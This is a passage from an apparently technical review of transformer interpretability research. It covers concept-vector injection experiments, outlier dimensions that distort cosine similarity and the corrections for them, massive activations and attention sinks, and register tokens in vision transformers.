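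Zou and colleagues chose the 300 concepts that worked best out of a large vocabulary but did not select among random directions, so their comparison is uneven. Accuracy would be lower for an average concept. Selecting the best random directions would not have raised their accuracy much in Gemma, where hardly any random injection led to a correct answer. The safe conclusion is that some concept vectors produce reports that random vectors of the same size do not.

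Random vectors also differ from concept vectors in more than meaning. Even a long random vector moves the state only a little along each direction that later layers respond to, because in a model with 4,096 dimensions its projection on any direction chosen in advance is typically about 1/64 of its norm. The random-vector control rules out a mechanism that responds only to the size of the added vector, but a model could still have one that responds to any unusual activity along the directions it normally uses. Using differences between the hidden states of unrelated texts as control vectors would test for this.

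#### Size and alignment

Among concept vectors, the norm predicts detection poorly. Macar and colleagues injected 500 concept vectors into Gemma3-27B, each scaled to four times its own length. The rank correlation between a vector's norm and its detection rate was −0.15. The detection rate had a correlation of 0.59 with the vector's projection on a direction that separates often-detected from rarely detected concepts. When they controlled for this projection, the correlation with the norm became positive, at 0.16. The norms had a standard deviation of only 21 per cent of their average, so this is a limited test of whether size affects detection.

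One experiment tested whether the chosen direction affects detection by giving often-detected concepts the projections of rarely detected ones onto that direction, leaving the rest of each vector unchanged. The detection rate fell from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent. Swapping everything except the projection instead lowered the rate to 44.4 per cent. Detection therefore depends on the chosen direction and on other directions too.

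They also injected the difference between two concept vectors, A − B, and its opposite, B − A. Both injections triggered detection in 23.3 per cent of pairs of often-detected concepts, compared with 3.2 per cent of pairs of rarely detected ones. No single projection could explain this result, because a linear score w·v changes sign when v does and so can't exceed a positive threshold in both cases. The model seems to respond to large movements either way along some axes, so size matters along those axes even though a large norm alone is not enough.

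Zou and colleagues separated size from alignment in the attention heads that influence whether the model reports an injection. A head computes its attention to a token from the dot product of a query vector and the token's key vector, so the effect of an injection depends on how much it changes the key and how well that change aligns with the query. The main component of the change in the keys was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for high-accuracy concepts as for low-accuracy ones, while the query's projection on it was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. Alignment differed more than size in all three models. This comparison is correlational, as they did not alter the alignment directly.

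#### Comparing strengths

Other evidence comes from changing the length of an injected vector but not its direction. Hahami and colleagues added the same concept vector to two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct which sentence had the stronger injected thought. They then swapped the strengths so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Accuracy reached 83 per cent for strengths of 3 and 7 at layer 3 and was 73 per cent for strengths of 2 and 6, but it fell to about 47 per cent on average for injections at layers 15 to 30.

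The 83 per cent is the best result from 60 combinations of layer and strengths, but each combination had 600 trials, so luck is unlikely to explain a result so far above 50 per cent. A general preference for "yes" can't explain it either. The model might still succeed without comparing anything, if the stronger injection draws more attention to its sentence and makes that sentence's number a more likely answer.

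The researchers varied only the length of the added vector, but much of that difference reaches later blocks as a change of angle. Because norms usually grow with depth, the same two strengths change the angle less at later layers. This could contribute to the fall in accuracy, which Hahami and colleagues attribute to the lack of remaining layers and to the model's tendency to recover from disturbances.

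Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by making the strength proportional to the norm of each state. They searched every layer of their three models for the best place to inject a vector, and still found it at layer 3 in Qwen and at the first layer in Llama and Gemma. Early injection therefore seems to help a model locate a disturbance. No one has yet tested at matched angles whether it also helps a model compare two strengths. Researchers also have yet to test whether models can compare the strengths of random vectors, which would show whether the ability extends beyond concept directions.

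## Outlier dimensions and misleading cosine similarity

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the lengths of the two vectors, but it does depend on how large their coordinates are relative to each other, and one very large coordinate can determine the angle almost alone. The film reviews with the states a = (100, 1, 0) and b = (100, −1, 0) have opposite sentiment, but their cosine similarity is

(100 × 100 − 1 × 1) / (100² + 1²) = 9,999 / 10,001 = 0.9998

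Subtracting the two reviews' average vector, (100, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). This changes their cosine similarity from almost 1 to −1.

Some coordinates in language models, called outlier dimensions, have a far larger average or variance across many tokens than the others. Because of them, researchers drew at least one conclusion about word meaning that later work reversed.

### The narrow cone

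If hidden states pointed in every direction equally often, a property called isotropy, the average cosine similarity between the states of random words would be zero. Ethayarajh (2019) found much higher averages in almost every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the states occupy a narrow cone.

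The same paper measured how much a word's state depends on its context. A word's self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between its states in different sentences. Because the cone raises every similarity, Ethayarajh subtracted the average for random words:

adjusted self-similarity = self-similarity − average similarity of random words

A score of 1 means context never changes the word's state, and a score near 0 means the state is almost entirely specific to its context. Scores fell with depth in all three models and nearly reached 0 in GPT-2's last layer, so Ethayarajh concluded that word representations are more context-specific in upper layers.

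A large coordinate still distorts the score after the subtraction. Suppose "wonderful" always has the state (100, 1, 0), "dreadful" always has (100, −1, 0), and the two are equally common. Each word has a self-similarity of 1. Half of all random pairs have a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.9998, so the average is 0.9999 and the adjusted score is 0.0001. By this measure the states are almost completely context-specific, even though context never changes them.

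### Cosine similarity by coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a handful of coordinates. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so cosine similarity is too:

cos(u, v) = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where cᵢ = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

For the two reviews, c₁ is 0.9999, c₂ is −0.0001 and c₃ is 0. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in the early transformers GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Each model has 768 coordinates, so an even split would be about 0.13 per cent each. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99 per cent of the total. In XLNet's final layer, the coordinate that contributed most had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

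After the five dimensions that contributed most were removed, the average similarity of random tokens never exceeded 0.25 in any layer of any model. Ethayarajh's measurements were correct, but the cone came from a few dimensions rather than the whole space.

A high average similarity doesn't necessarily spoil comparisons. In the film-review example, the first coordinate accounts for nearly all of every similarity, but it is constant, so the second coordinate still determines which pairs are more similar than others. A coordinate that varies widely does more harm. If the first coordinate were 10 or −10 at random, the opposite reviews (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) would have a similarity of 0.98, while the matching reviews (10, 1, 0) and (−10, 1, 0) would have −0.98. The average over random pairs would be about zero, so it would not reveal the problem.

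Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the largest contributor and recalculated all the similarities. The squared correlation between the old and new values, r², is the share of variation in the original similarities that the remaining 767 coordinates can explain.

| Model and layer | Average similarity | Share from the largest contributor | r² after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
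| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 |

In BERT's layer 11, the cosine similarity of two tokens computed without that one coordinate barely predicts their similarity computed with it. In GPT-2, the largest contributor raised the average similarity but caused little of the variation. Removing three coordinates, however, lowered the r² between the original and recomputed similarities to 0.23. That figure is less certain because the paper gives identical results for removing three and five coordinates at every layer of every transformer, which looks like a copying error.

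### The reversal about late layers

A similarity measure dominated by one coordinate could still be informative about the model if the model relied on the same coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate to zero in one layer at a time and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity changed the predictions very little. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

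A coordinate can be huge and have little effect if the weights that multiply it are small, as in the output-preserving rescalings in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026). In the last layer, a coordinate can also be huge without changing the output probabilities if it adds the same amount, such as 50, to the logit of every token in the vocabulary.

The finding changed the verdict on late layers. Earlier researchers had compared cosine similarities with people's ratings of how similar two words are, and found little or no correlation in the last layers of these models. A common explanation was that late layers give up general knowledge of words in favour of the prediction task. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the comparison after standardizing each coordinate:

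zᵢ = (hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i over a large sample of text. The comparison used 4,577 word pairs, with each word's states averaged over 200 to 500 sentences. After standardization, late layers matched human ratings of the pairs as well as middle layers did, and sometimes better. The late layers already contained the information about word meaning, but cosine similarity before standardization had mostly reflected the outlier dimensions.

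Removing five coordinates also changed Ethayarajh's result about context. Occurrences of the same word were then more similar to each other than random words were in every layer of every model, including the last layer of GPT-2. The evidence on human ratings covers only the meanings of single words, averaged over many sentences, so it doesn't rule out that late layers lose other kinds of information.

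### Evidence that outlier dimensions matter

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) reported a seemingly opposite result. They looked for coordinates where LayerNorm's gain and offset were both unusually large in many layers, and found two in BERT-base. Setting the gains and offsets at those coordinates to zero throughout the model, 48 weights in all, raised its prediction loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing the same number of weights in RoBERTa raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Disabling equally many random coordinates changed the loss by about 0.01 in both models.

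Weight size did not fully explain the damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues instead disabled BERT's 24 largest gains, regardless of position, along with the matching offsets, the loss rose only to 2.74. Choosing the 24 largest offsets raised it to 3.42. Disabling the two outlier dimensions did more harm because they occupied the same position across layers.

They also fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) to rate how similar two sentences are. Disabling both outlier dimensions after fine-tuning lowered its score by 44.1 points, from 88.8, but disabling them before fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.6 points, so the model could learn the task almost as well without them.

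Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, went further and tried to perform whole tasks with one outlier dimension. They fine-tuned eight models on five yes-or-no tasks, then classified each input by whether the coordinate with the largest variance was above or below a threshold. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent.

| Model and task | Full model | One coordinate |
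|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sentiment of film reviews | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Pythia-410M, whether a text answers a question | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| BERT, whether a text answers a question | 90.1 | 69.7 |
| RoBERTa, whether a text answers a question | 92.8 | 59.7 |
| Pythia-410M, whether one sentence follows from another | 71.9 | 47.7 |

In GPT-2, the largest outlier dimension, one of 768, performed nearly as well as the full model. BERT's largest outlier dimension was far less useful, but using only the fifth largest lost just 0.56 per cent of the full model's performance on the same task. Rudman and colleagues warn against generalizing from one model to others.

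A threshold on one coordinate is a very simple probe, so the paper would need an intervention to support its stronger claim that this value drives the model's decisions. Fine-tuning on a yes-or-no task also pushes the final state to encode a single answer, and a coordinate with large variance is a natural place to encode it. GPT-2's outlier dimension may have had nothing to do with sentiment before fine-tuning.

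### How the findings fit together

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how many layers the researchers changed. Timkey and van Schijndel ablated a coordinate in one layer, while Kovaleva and colleagues disabled it in all of them. When they disabled the outlier dimensions only in BERT's last layer, Kovaleva and colleagues too saw no disruption, but the damage grew as they included earlier layers.

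A coordinate can also matter to a model's behaviour without dominating it. Suppose a coordinate supplies 88 per cent of the average cosine similarity but accounts for 5 per cent of the total effect of all single-coordinate ablations. Cosine similarity greatly overstates its role, but the coordinate still has about 38 times the effect of an average one. Timkey and van Schijndel report that ablating the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity often changed predictions more than ablating others did.

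The damage from ablating an outlier dimension also doesn't show that the dimension carries information about the input. Kovaleva and colleagues set both the gain and the offset to zero, which removes any constant part of the coordinate along with its variation. Replacing the coordinate with its average would show which of the two the model needed.

One paper selects coordinates by their contribution to cosine similarity, another by LayerNorm weights, and the third by variance. A coordinate can have a very large mean and little variance, or a mean near zero and very high variance, so "outlier dimension" covers coordinates that may have little in common.

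### What outlier dimensions do in newer models

These experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its typical value across 50,000 passages was among the most extreme 1 per cent of all values in the layer. This excludes extreme values that occur on only a few tokens, which have a different role. The table shows next-token accuracy for some of the models before and after the researchers set all the outliers to zero.

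| Model | Outliers | Average size, in standard deviations | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 8.8 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 9.8 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 17.2 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 29.1 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Ablating the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 per cent. Ablating the most extreme outliers, which were in OPT-13B, had almost no effect, while ablating much smaller ones in Qwen and Pythia had a large effect. The number of outliers also differs between models, but the Gemma and OPT results would still be surprising if an outlier's size reliably indicated its importance.

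In five of the eight models, the outliers favour common tokens such as "the" and "in". When only its 36 outliers were kept, Pythia-12B predicted 195 different tokens across the dataset, compared with 7,504 normally. To find out how such a model predicts rarer tokens, Macocco and colleagues split each logit into the parts contributed by the outliers and by all other coordinates. When Pythia-12B predicted "States", correctly or not, its outliers added about 5 to the logit of "the", as much as when it predicted "the". The other 5,084 coordinates outweighed this contribution. In OPT-13B, the contributions of the four outliers cancelled almost exactly.

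The outliers in Pythia therefore work much like a constant that favours frequent words. They are large and the model uses them, but their size carries little information about the input text. Cosine similarity between final states would mostly reflect this shared constant.

These results also limit the earlier conclusion about last layers. Removing outliers from the last layer alone had little effect on GPT-2 and XLNet, but it reduced Qwen's accuracy by more than a third. The newer experiment removed all the outliers together, and the models differ in many ways, so it isn't clear which difference explains the larger drop.

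### Corrections and their costs

Researchers can keep a few coordinates from dominating a comparison in several ways, but each method changes which vectors count as similar and can discard information the model uses.

#### Centering

Subtracting the average state is enough for the two film reviews, where the large coordinate is constant, but not when a large coordinate also varies. After Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted the average, one to three coordinates still largely determined the cosine similarities in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

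Centering also depends on the texts used to calculate the average. If they are all favourable reviews with the state (100, 1, 0), centering turns each state into the zero vector and removes the sentiment the reviews share.

The model can also use the average that centering removes. Suppose a neuron in a feed-forward block takes the dot product of the state with the weights (−0.02, 1, 0) and is active when the result is positive. For the favourable review, the result is −2 + 1 = −1, so the neuron is off. For the centered state (0, 1, 0), the result is 1, so the neuron seems to be on. Centering removed the constant of 100, which kept the neuron off unless sentiment was above 2.

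*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) found this arrangement in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. In the middle layers, the average state accounted for most of what kept neurons off by default in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and its typical effect was about 50 times that of the neurons' own offsets. Tuomi removed the projection on the average direction while the model ran and measured the change in its predictions as a KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. The divergence was 1.43 at layer 6 and 0.27 at layer 14, compared with about 0.02 for an equally large change along a random direction. Removing the projection at every measured layer from the sixth onward raised the divergence to 4.38.

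Centering a copy of the states for analysis avoids this damage because the model still runs on the originals. But Tuomi points out that an explanation based on centered states omits the term that keeps most neurons off.

#### Standardizing

Standardization also handles coordinates that vary too much, and it was the most successful correction in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison with human ratings. Its main drawback is that it gives every coordinate the same variance, whether or not the model uses it. If the third coordinate of the film reviews were 0.001 or −0.001 because of rounding, standardization would turn it into 1 or −1, as large as the sentiment coordinate. A coordinate that never varies can't be standardized, since its standard deviation is zero.

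The result of standardization also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose states have a standard deviation of 100 along (1, 1)/√2 and 1 along (1, −1)/√2. Both coordinates then have a standard deviation of about 71, so standardization divides them by the same number and the high-variance direction still dominates cosine similarity. Rotating the residual stream of an RMSNorm model can produce this situation without changing any output.

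How much standardization matters varies between models, and Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, report their results both ways. They studied words such as "walk" that can be a noun or a verb, and split the average state of word i in class c into four parts:

average state = μ + αᵢ + β_c + γᵢ_c

The overall average is μ, the word's contribution in either class is α, the class's contribution is β, and γ is specific to the combination, such as "walk" as a verb. They measured the share of γ in the combined squared length of α, β and γ. They also measured the overlap between word and class, which is the fraction of the squared length of the α vectors that lies along the class direction. For the rescaled figures, they first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation. BabyLM is a family of models trained on a corpus of only 100 million words.

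| Model | Share of γ, rescaled | Share of γ, raw | Overlap, rescaled | Overlap, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 1.3B | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.0035 | 0.0036 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.0058 | 0.0081 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.244 | 0.242 | 0.0067 | 0.0195 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.242 | 0.238 | 0.0055 | 0.0234 |

The share of γ hardly changed in any model, so that finding doesn't depend on the correction. The overlap was about three times as large without rescaling in Pythia 410M and four times as large in Pythia 1.4B. For Pythia 410M, a random direction would give an overlap of about 0.001, so the result is 7 times chance with rescaling and 20 times chance without it. Word and class are nearly perpendicular either way, but anyone reporting how far they are from perpendicular would need to specify the scaling.

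#### Whitening

Whitening equalizes the variance along every direction, including those that don't line up with an axis. With Σ as the covariance matrix, the version that changes the vectors least is

z = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ)

The causal inner product uses the same matrix power on unembedding vectors. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) applied whitening to tests of social bias, which measure, for example, whether one group's names have higher cosine similarities with pleasant words than another group's. In GPT-2, whitening lowered the average cosine similarity between random states from 0.997 to nearly zero. Across ten tests and seven models, more than 30 per cent of the results gained or lost statistical significance, and measured biases grew in some cases and shrank in others.

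Whitening also improved agreement with standard word-similarity ratings in the models with the most dominant directions. This improvement is a reason to prefer the new bias results, but it doesn't prove them right, because a correction that helps with ordinary word meanings might still distort a particular social association.

Whitening has a drawback similar to that of standardization, but it affects every direction. A difference of 1 unit shrinks to 0.01 along a direction with a standard deviation of 100, and grows to 100 along one with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, where a single high-variance coordinate held the sentiment information, whitening would greatly reduce that coordinate's influence. Deleting the leading directions, another common correction, could remove the information altogether. That method is also sensitive to how many directions are deleted, and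 no number significantly improved GPT-2's last layer in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests.

#### Rank correlation

Another option is to leave the states unchanged and compare them with rank correlation, which replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector. A value of 100 then has the same effect as any other value that ranks first. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. In the nine models whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, rank correlation agreed better with human labels than cosine similarity did, by an average of 0.053 on a scale where perfect agreement is 1. In the other ten, the best alternative to cosine similarity gained only 0.001. The share of variance in the single largest coordinate predicted the gain well, with a rank correlation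 of 0.86 across models, so it is a quick check to run before trusting cosine similarity.

Parupudi describes the effect as directional, not a matter of magnitude, because it remained after scaling every vector to length 1. That scaling removes only each vector's overall norm. It preserves the relative sizes of the coordinates, which allow one coordinate to dominate the angle.

Ranks discard those relative sizes, even when they are useful. The states (100, 1, 0) and (100, 50, 0) have the same ranks, and so a rank correlation of 1, although sentiment is 50 times stronger in the second. The two original reviews, (100, 1, 0) and (100, −1, 0), have a rank correlation of 0.5, which distinguishes them but still makes opposite reviews look moderately alike.

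## Massive activations and attention sinks

The largest numbers in a transformer's hidden states are often almost the same for every text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, where the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477 and the median was 0.2. They called a value a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. Unlike outlier dimensions, massive activations occur at only a few tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Neither coordinate is among the 10 outlier dimensions the researchers found in the model.

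Tokens with massive activations are usually also attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Ranking tokens by norm or attention weight would therefore put the first word of nearly every text at or near the top.

### How the values arise and disappear

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama and Qwen models. It starts in an early feed-forward block, the fourth of the 64 blocks in Llama 2 7B. For the affected tokens, each neuron in this block multiplies two nearly linear functions of its input, so each output coordinate is a quadratic function of the input. In the few coordinates that become massive, one term dominates:

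F(x)ₖ ≈ λₖ(s·x)²

Here x is the normalized state, s is a direction of length 1, and λₖ is a very large number for coordinate k. The output scales with the square of the cosine similarity between x and s, so a similarity of 0.9 produces 81 times the output of a similarity of 0.1. The direction s is almost the same for all affected coordinates, so they become massive together and in nearly fixed proportions.

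The first token lines up with s because of its position. It can attend only to itself, so the earlier attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text, and that map turns almost any token towards s. When the researchers put each of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 vocabulary items in first position, 31,887 developed massive activations. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they change in a similar way.

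The values then persist because later blocks only add to the residual stream, and the middle blocks' contributions to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that once the values had appeared in Qwen3-4B, the norm and direction of the first token's state hardly changed across inputs and middle layers. Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so the inputs began with ordinary text, and a shared first-token embedding can't explain the similarity.

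Normalization removes most of what still distinguishes these states. Suppose two film reviews begin with "Wonderful" and "Dreadful", and the third of four coordinates represents sentiment. Before the early block, the two states are (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, −1, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0. The block adds 2,500 to the first coordinate and −1,500 to the second. After RMSNorm, the states are

(1.715, −1.029, 0.0007, 0.0007) and (1.715, −1.029, −0.0007, 0.0007)

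Their cosine similarity is now almost exactly 1, and later blocks receive the sentiment coordinate at about 1/2,000 of its earlier strength.

An attention head computes a token's key from this normalized state, so the key is also nearly constant. In some heads, other tokens' queries match this key better than the keys of ordinary tokens, and the token becomes a sink. The sink's value vector is close to zero, so attending to it adds little to the head's output, as with BERT's heavy attention to separators. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks (block 62 in Llama 2 7B) add values of about the same size and opposite sign, which returns the state to a normal range.

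How much attention other tokens give the sink can still depend on the text. A head that gives the sink a weight of 0.9 has only 0.1 left for everything else, so attending to the sink can almost switch the head off. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the strength of sinks varied with the prompt, while massive activations appeared at the same layer every time. The input-specific information is therefore in how much attention a head gives the sink, not in the sink's own state.

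### Suppressing one without the other

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether massive activations and attention sinks depend on each other. The table shows some of their changes. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are across heads.

| Change to training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
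| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss measured only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| A gate on each head, computed from the current state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

Normalizing the block outputs greatly reduced the largest activation but left the sinks almost unchanged. Leaving early positions out of the loss produced far fewer sinks but made the largest activation ten times as large. Neither change worsened perplexity on web text, though that is a limited measure of what a model can do. Sinks seem to help heads that mostly use nearby words ignore the rest of a text, and an explicit gate has the same effect without sinks.

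An experiment on LLaMA3 8B seems to conflict with these results, but it tested a model that had already learned to form sinks by means of massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the start token, which prevented the massive activation, and the share of heads with a sink fell from between 85 and 100 per cent to zero. This shows that the trained model depends on massive activations to form sinks. It doesn't show that every model does, because a model trained without them can learn another way.

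Massive activations may also have a function beyond creating sinks. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that massive activations and sinks together prevent too much mixing of information between tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues had proposed that massive activations supply a constant that attention needs. When they trained GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head, massive activations disappeared and performance stayed the same.

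OpenAI's GPT-OSS models are an exception, since they keep massive activations even though each head has a learned sink term. One possible reason is that each head's term is a fixed number, so it can absorb attention but doesn't change with the current query, as the score from a learned key does.

### Zero and average ablation

To test whether models need these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues also set them to either zero or their average over 100 texts, only at the layer where they first appear. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text. The first two rows are from the 2024 paper and the rest are from the 2025 paper.

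| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Setting at most four massive activations to zero destroyed LLaMA2-7B's ability to predict text and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94 per cent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. LLaMA2-7B therefore depends on these activations being large, but it makes almost no use of how they vary from one text to another.

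That variation is large in absolute terms. The largest value averaged 2,557, and its standard deviation of 141 is hundreds of times the size of a typical activation. The second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. Both standard deviations are 5.5 per cent of the average, as expected if the two values rise and fall together. RMSNorm converts 2,500 and −1,500 to 1.715 and −1.029, and the results are the same if both inputs are first multiplied by 1.05, so almost none of such a change would reach later blocks.

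Zeroing massive activations can do great damage because it affects more than the token it changes. If a sink with an attention weight of 0.9 loses its special key, the head may spread that weight over the other tokens and collect up to ten times as much from them. The damage is therefore poor evidence that the zeroed values held information about the text.

The average has to be calculated over tokens that have the massive activation. If one token in 4,096 has a value of 2,500 and the rest are near zero, the average over all tokens is about 0.6. Replacing 2,500 with 0.6 is nearly the same as zero ablation. Owen and colleagues avoided this by calculating separate averages for first tokens and later ones. This still leaves the massive activation on the same tokens, so it preserves the information that a token comes first or is a delimiter.

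Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B are exceptions to the claim that massive activations are indispensable. Activations in the Gemma 3 models can exceed about 65,500, the limit of a common 16-bit number format. But setting them to zero in the 12-billion-parameter model barely changed perplexity. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would fail without their massive activations. They also found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B.

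### What sets their size

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) studied how massive activations grow during training. The coordinates that carry them depend on the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in seed had no top-three coordinate in common. In the run they followed closely, the final top three had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

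The size of massive activations depends partly on weight decay, the training penalty on large weights. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the penalty's strength, so making the penalty four times as strong would about halve the peak. Without weight decay, the size did not peak during the experiment. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, while perplexity got slightly worse. Two models could therefore have massive activations of very different sizes because of a training setting unrelated to any concept.

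Different measures of size can also move in opposite directions. If the largest value falls from 1,000 to 800 while the median falls from 1 to 0.5, the ratio between them rises from 1,000 to 1,600. McClendon and colleagues observed this pattern during training, so whether massive activations are growing can depend on the measure used.

A large state may be useful mainly during training. Every later token can attend to the sink, so gradients from many tokens add up there. Normalization scales the gradient by 1/RMS, so a larger state shrinks it more. When McClendon and colleagues ablated large coordinates one at a time in a 51-million-parameter model, the gradient times the RMS stayed nearly constant. Removing the massive activation affected the gradient only by changing the RMS, and only by about 5 per cent. In larger, longer-trained models, the top few values exceed the rest by much more,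 so this result may not hold.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that massive activations also keep neurons active when a model's input changes slightly. Suppose a neuron is active when its input is positive, and the text contributes between −1 and 1 to that input. If a massive activation adds a constant 2, the neuron stays active for every text. In language models and in image classifiers that are not transformers, the researchers found that massive activations appeared together with resistance to adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to alter a prediction.

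In a small GPT model, 59.4 per cent of predictions stayed the same under attack. Zeroing the four largest activations reduced this to 2.0 per cent, while zeroing four random ones reduced it only to 57.3 per cent. Zeroing the largest four also lowered accuracy without an attack from 63.5 to 26.0 per cent, so part of the loss may reflect general damage. Setting those activations to their averages would be a better test, because the model should stay robust if its robustness comes from a constant offset.

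### The dispute over register tokens

Replacing zero ablation with average ablation changed a published conclusion about vision transformers. These models treat each patch of an image as a token, and they usually add a class token, whose final state represents the whole image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2 per cent of the patch tokens in the large model DINOv2 had norms roughly ten times as high as the rest. These high-norm tokens were mostly in uniform background areas.

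Probes suggested that these tokens held less local information and more information about the whole image than ordinary tokens did. A linear probe identified a patch's position from its token 41.7 per cent of the time for ordinary tokens and 22.8 per cent for high-norm ones. Darcet and colleagues then classified whole images from a single token. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Token | ImageNet | Aircraft models | Car models |
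|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 |
| High-norm patch | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 |
| Class token | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 |

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store and process global information. The paper added empty tokens called registers to the input so that the model could use those instead. Models trained with registers no longer had high-norm patches, and they did as well or better on most tasks.

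Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this interpretation by replacing every register's state at every layer with its average over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy barely changed across four model sizes, going from 81.9 to 81.7 per cent, 84.8 to 85.0, 86.3 to 86.2, and staying at 87.0. It should have fallen sharply if the model needed registers to collect information about the current image. They concluded that registers act as learned constants.

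The two papers tested different tokens, because Darcet and colleagues probed high-norm patches in a model without registers. Their findings are also compatible. In the example with the two film reviews, a probe on the raw states can recover the sentiment coordinate perfectly even though later blocks receive almost none of it. A high-norm token can therefore contain information that a probe can recover but the rest of the model hardly uses.

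Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, compared zeroing with three other replacements. The table gives a small DINOv3 model's accuracy in classifying images and in matching patches between images, its score on a standard measure of image-region labelling, and the cosine similarity of its patch states to their normal values.

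| Replacement for the registers | Classification | Matching | Region labelling | Patch similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 1.000 |
| Zero | 25.4 | 57.8 | 47.6 | 0.584 |
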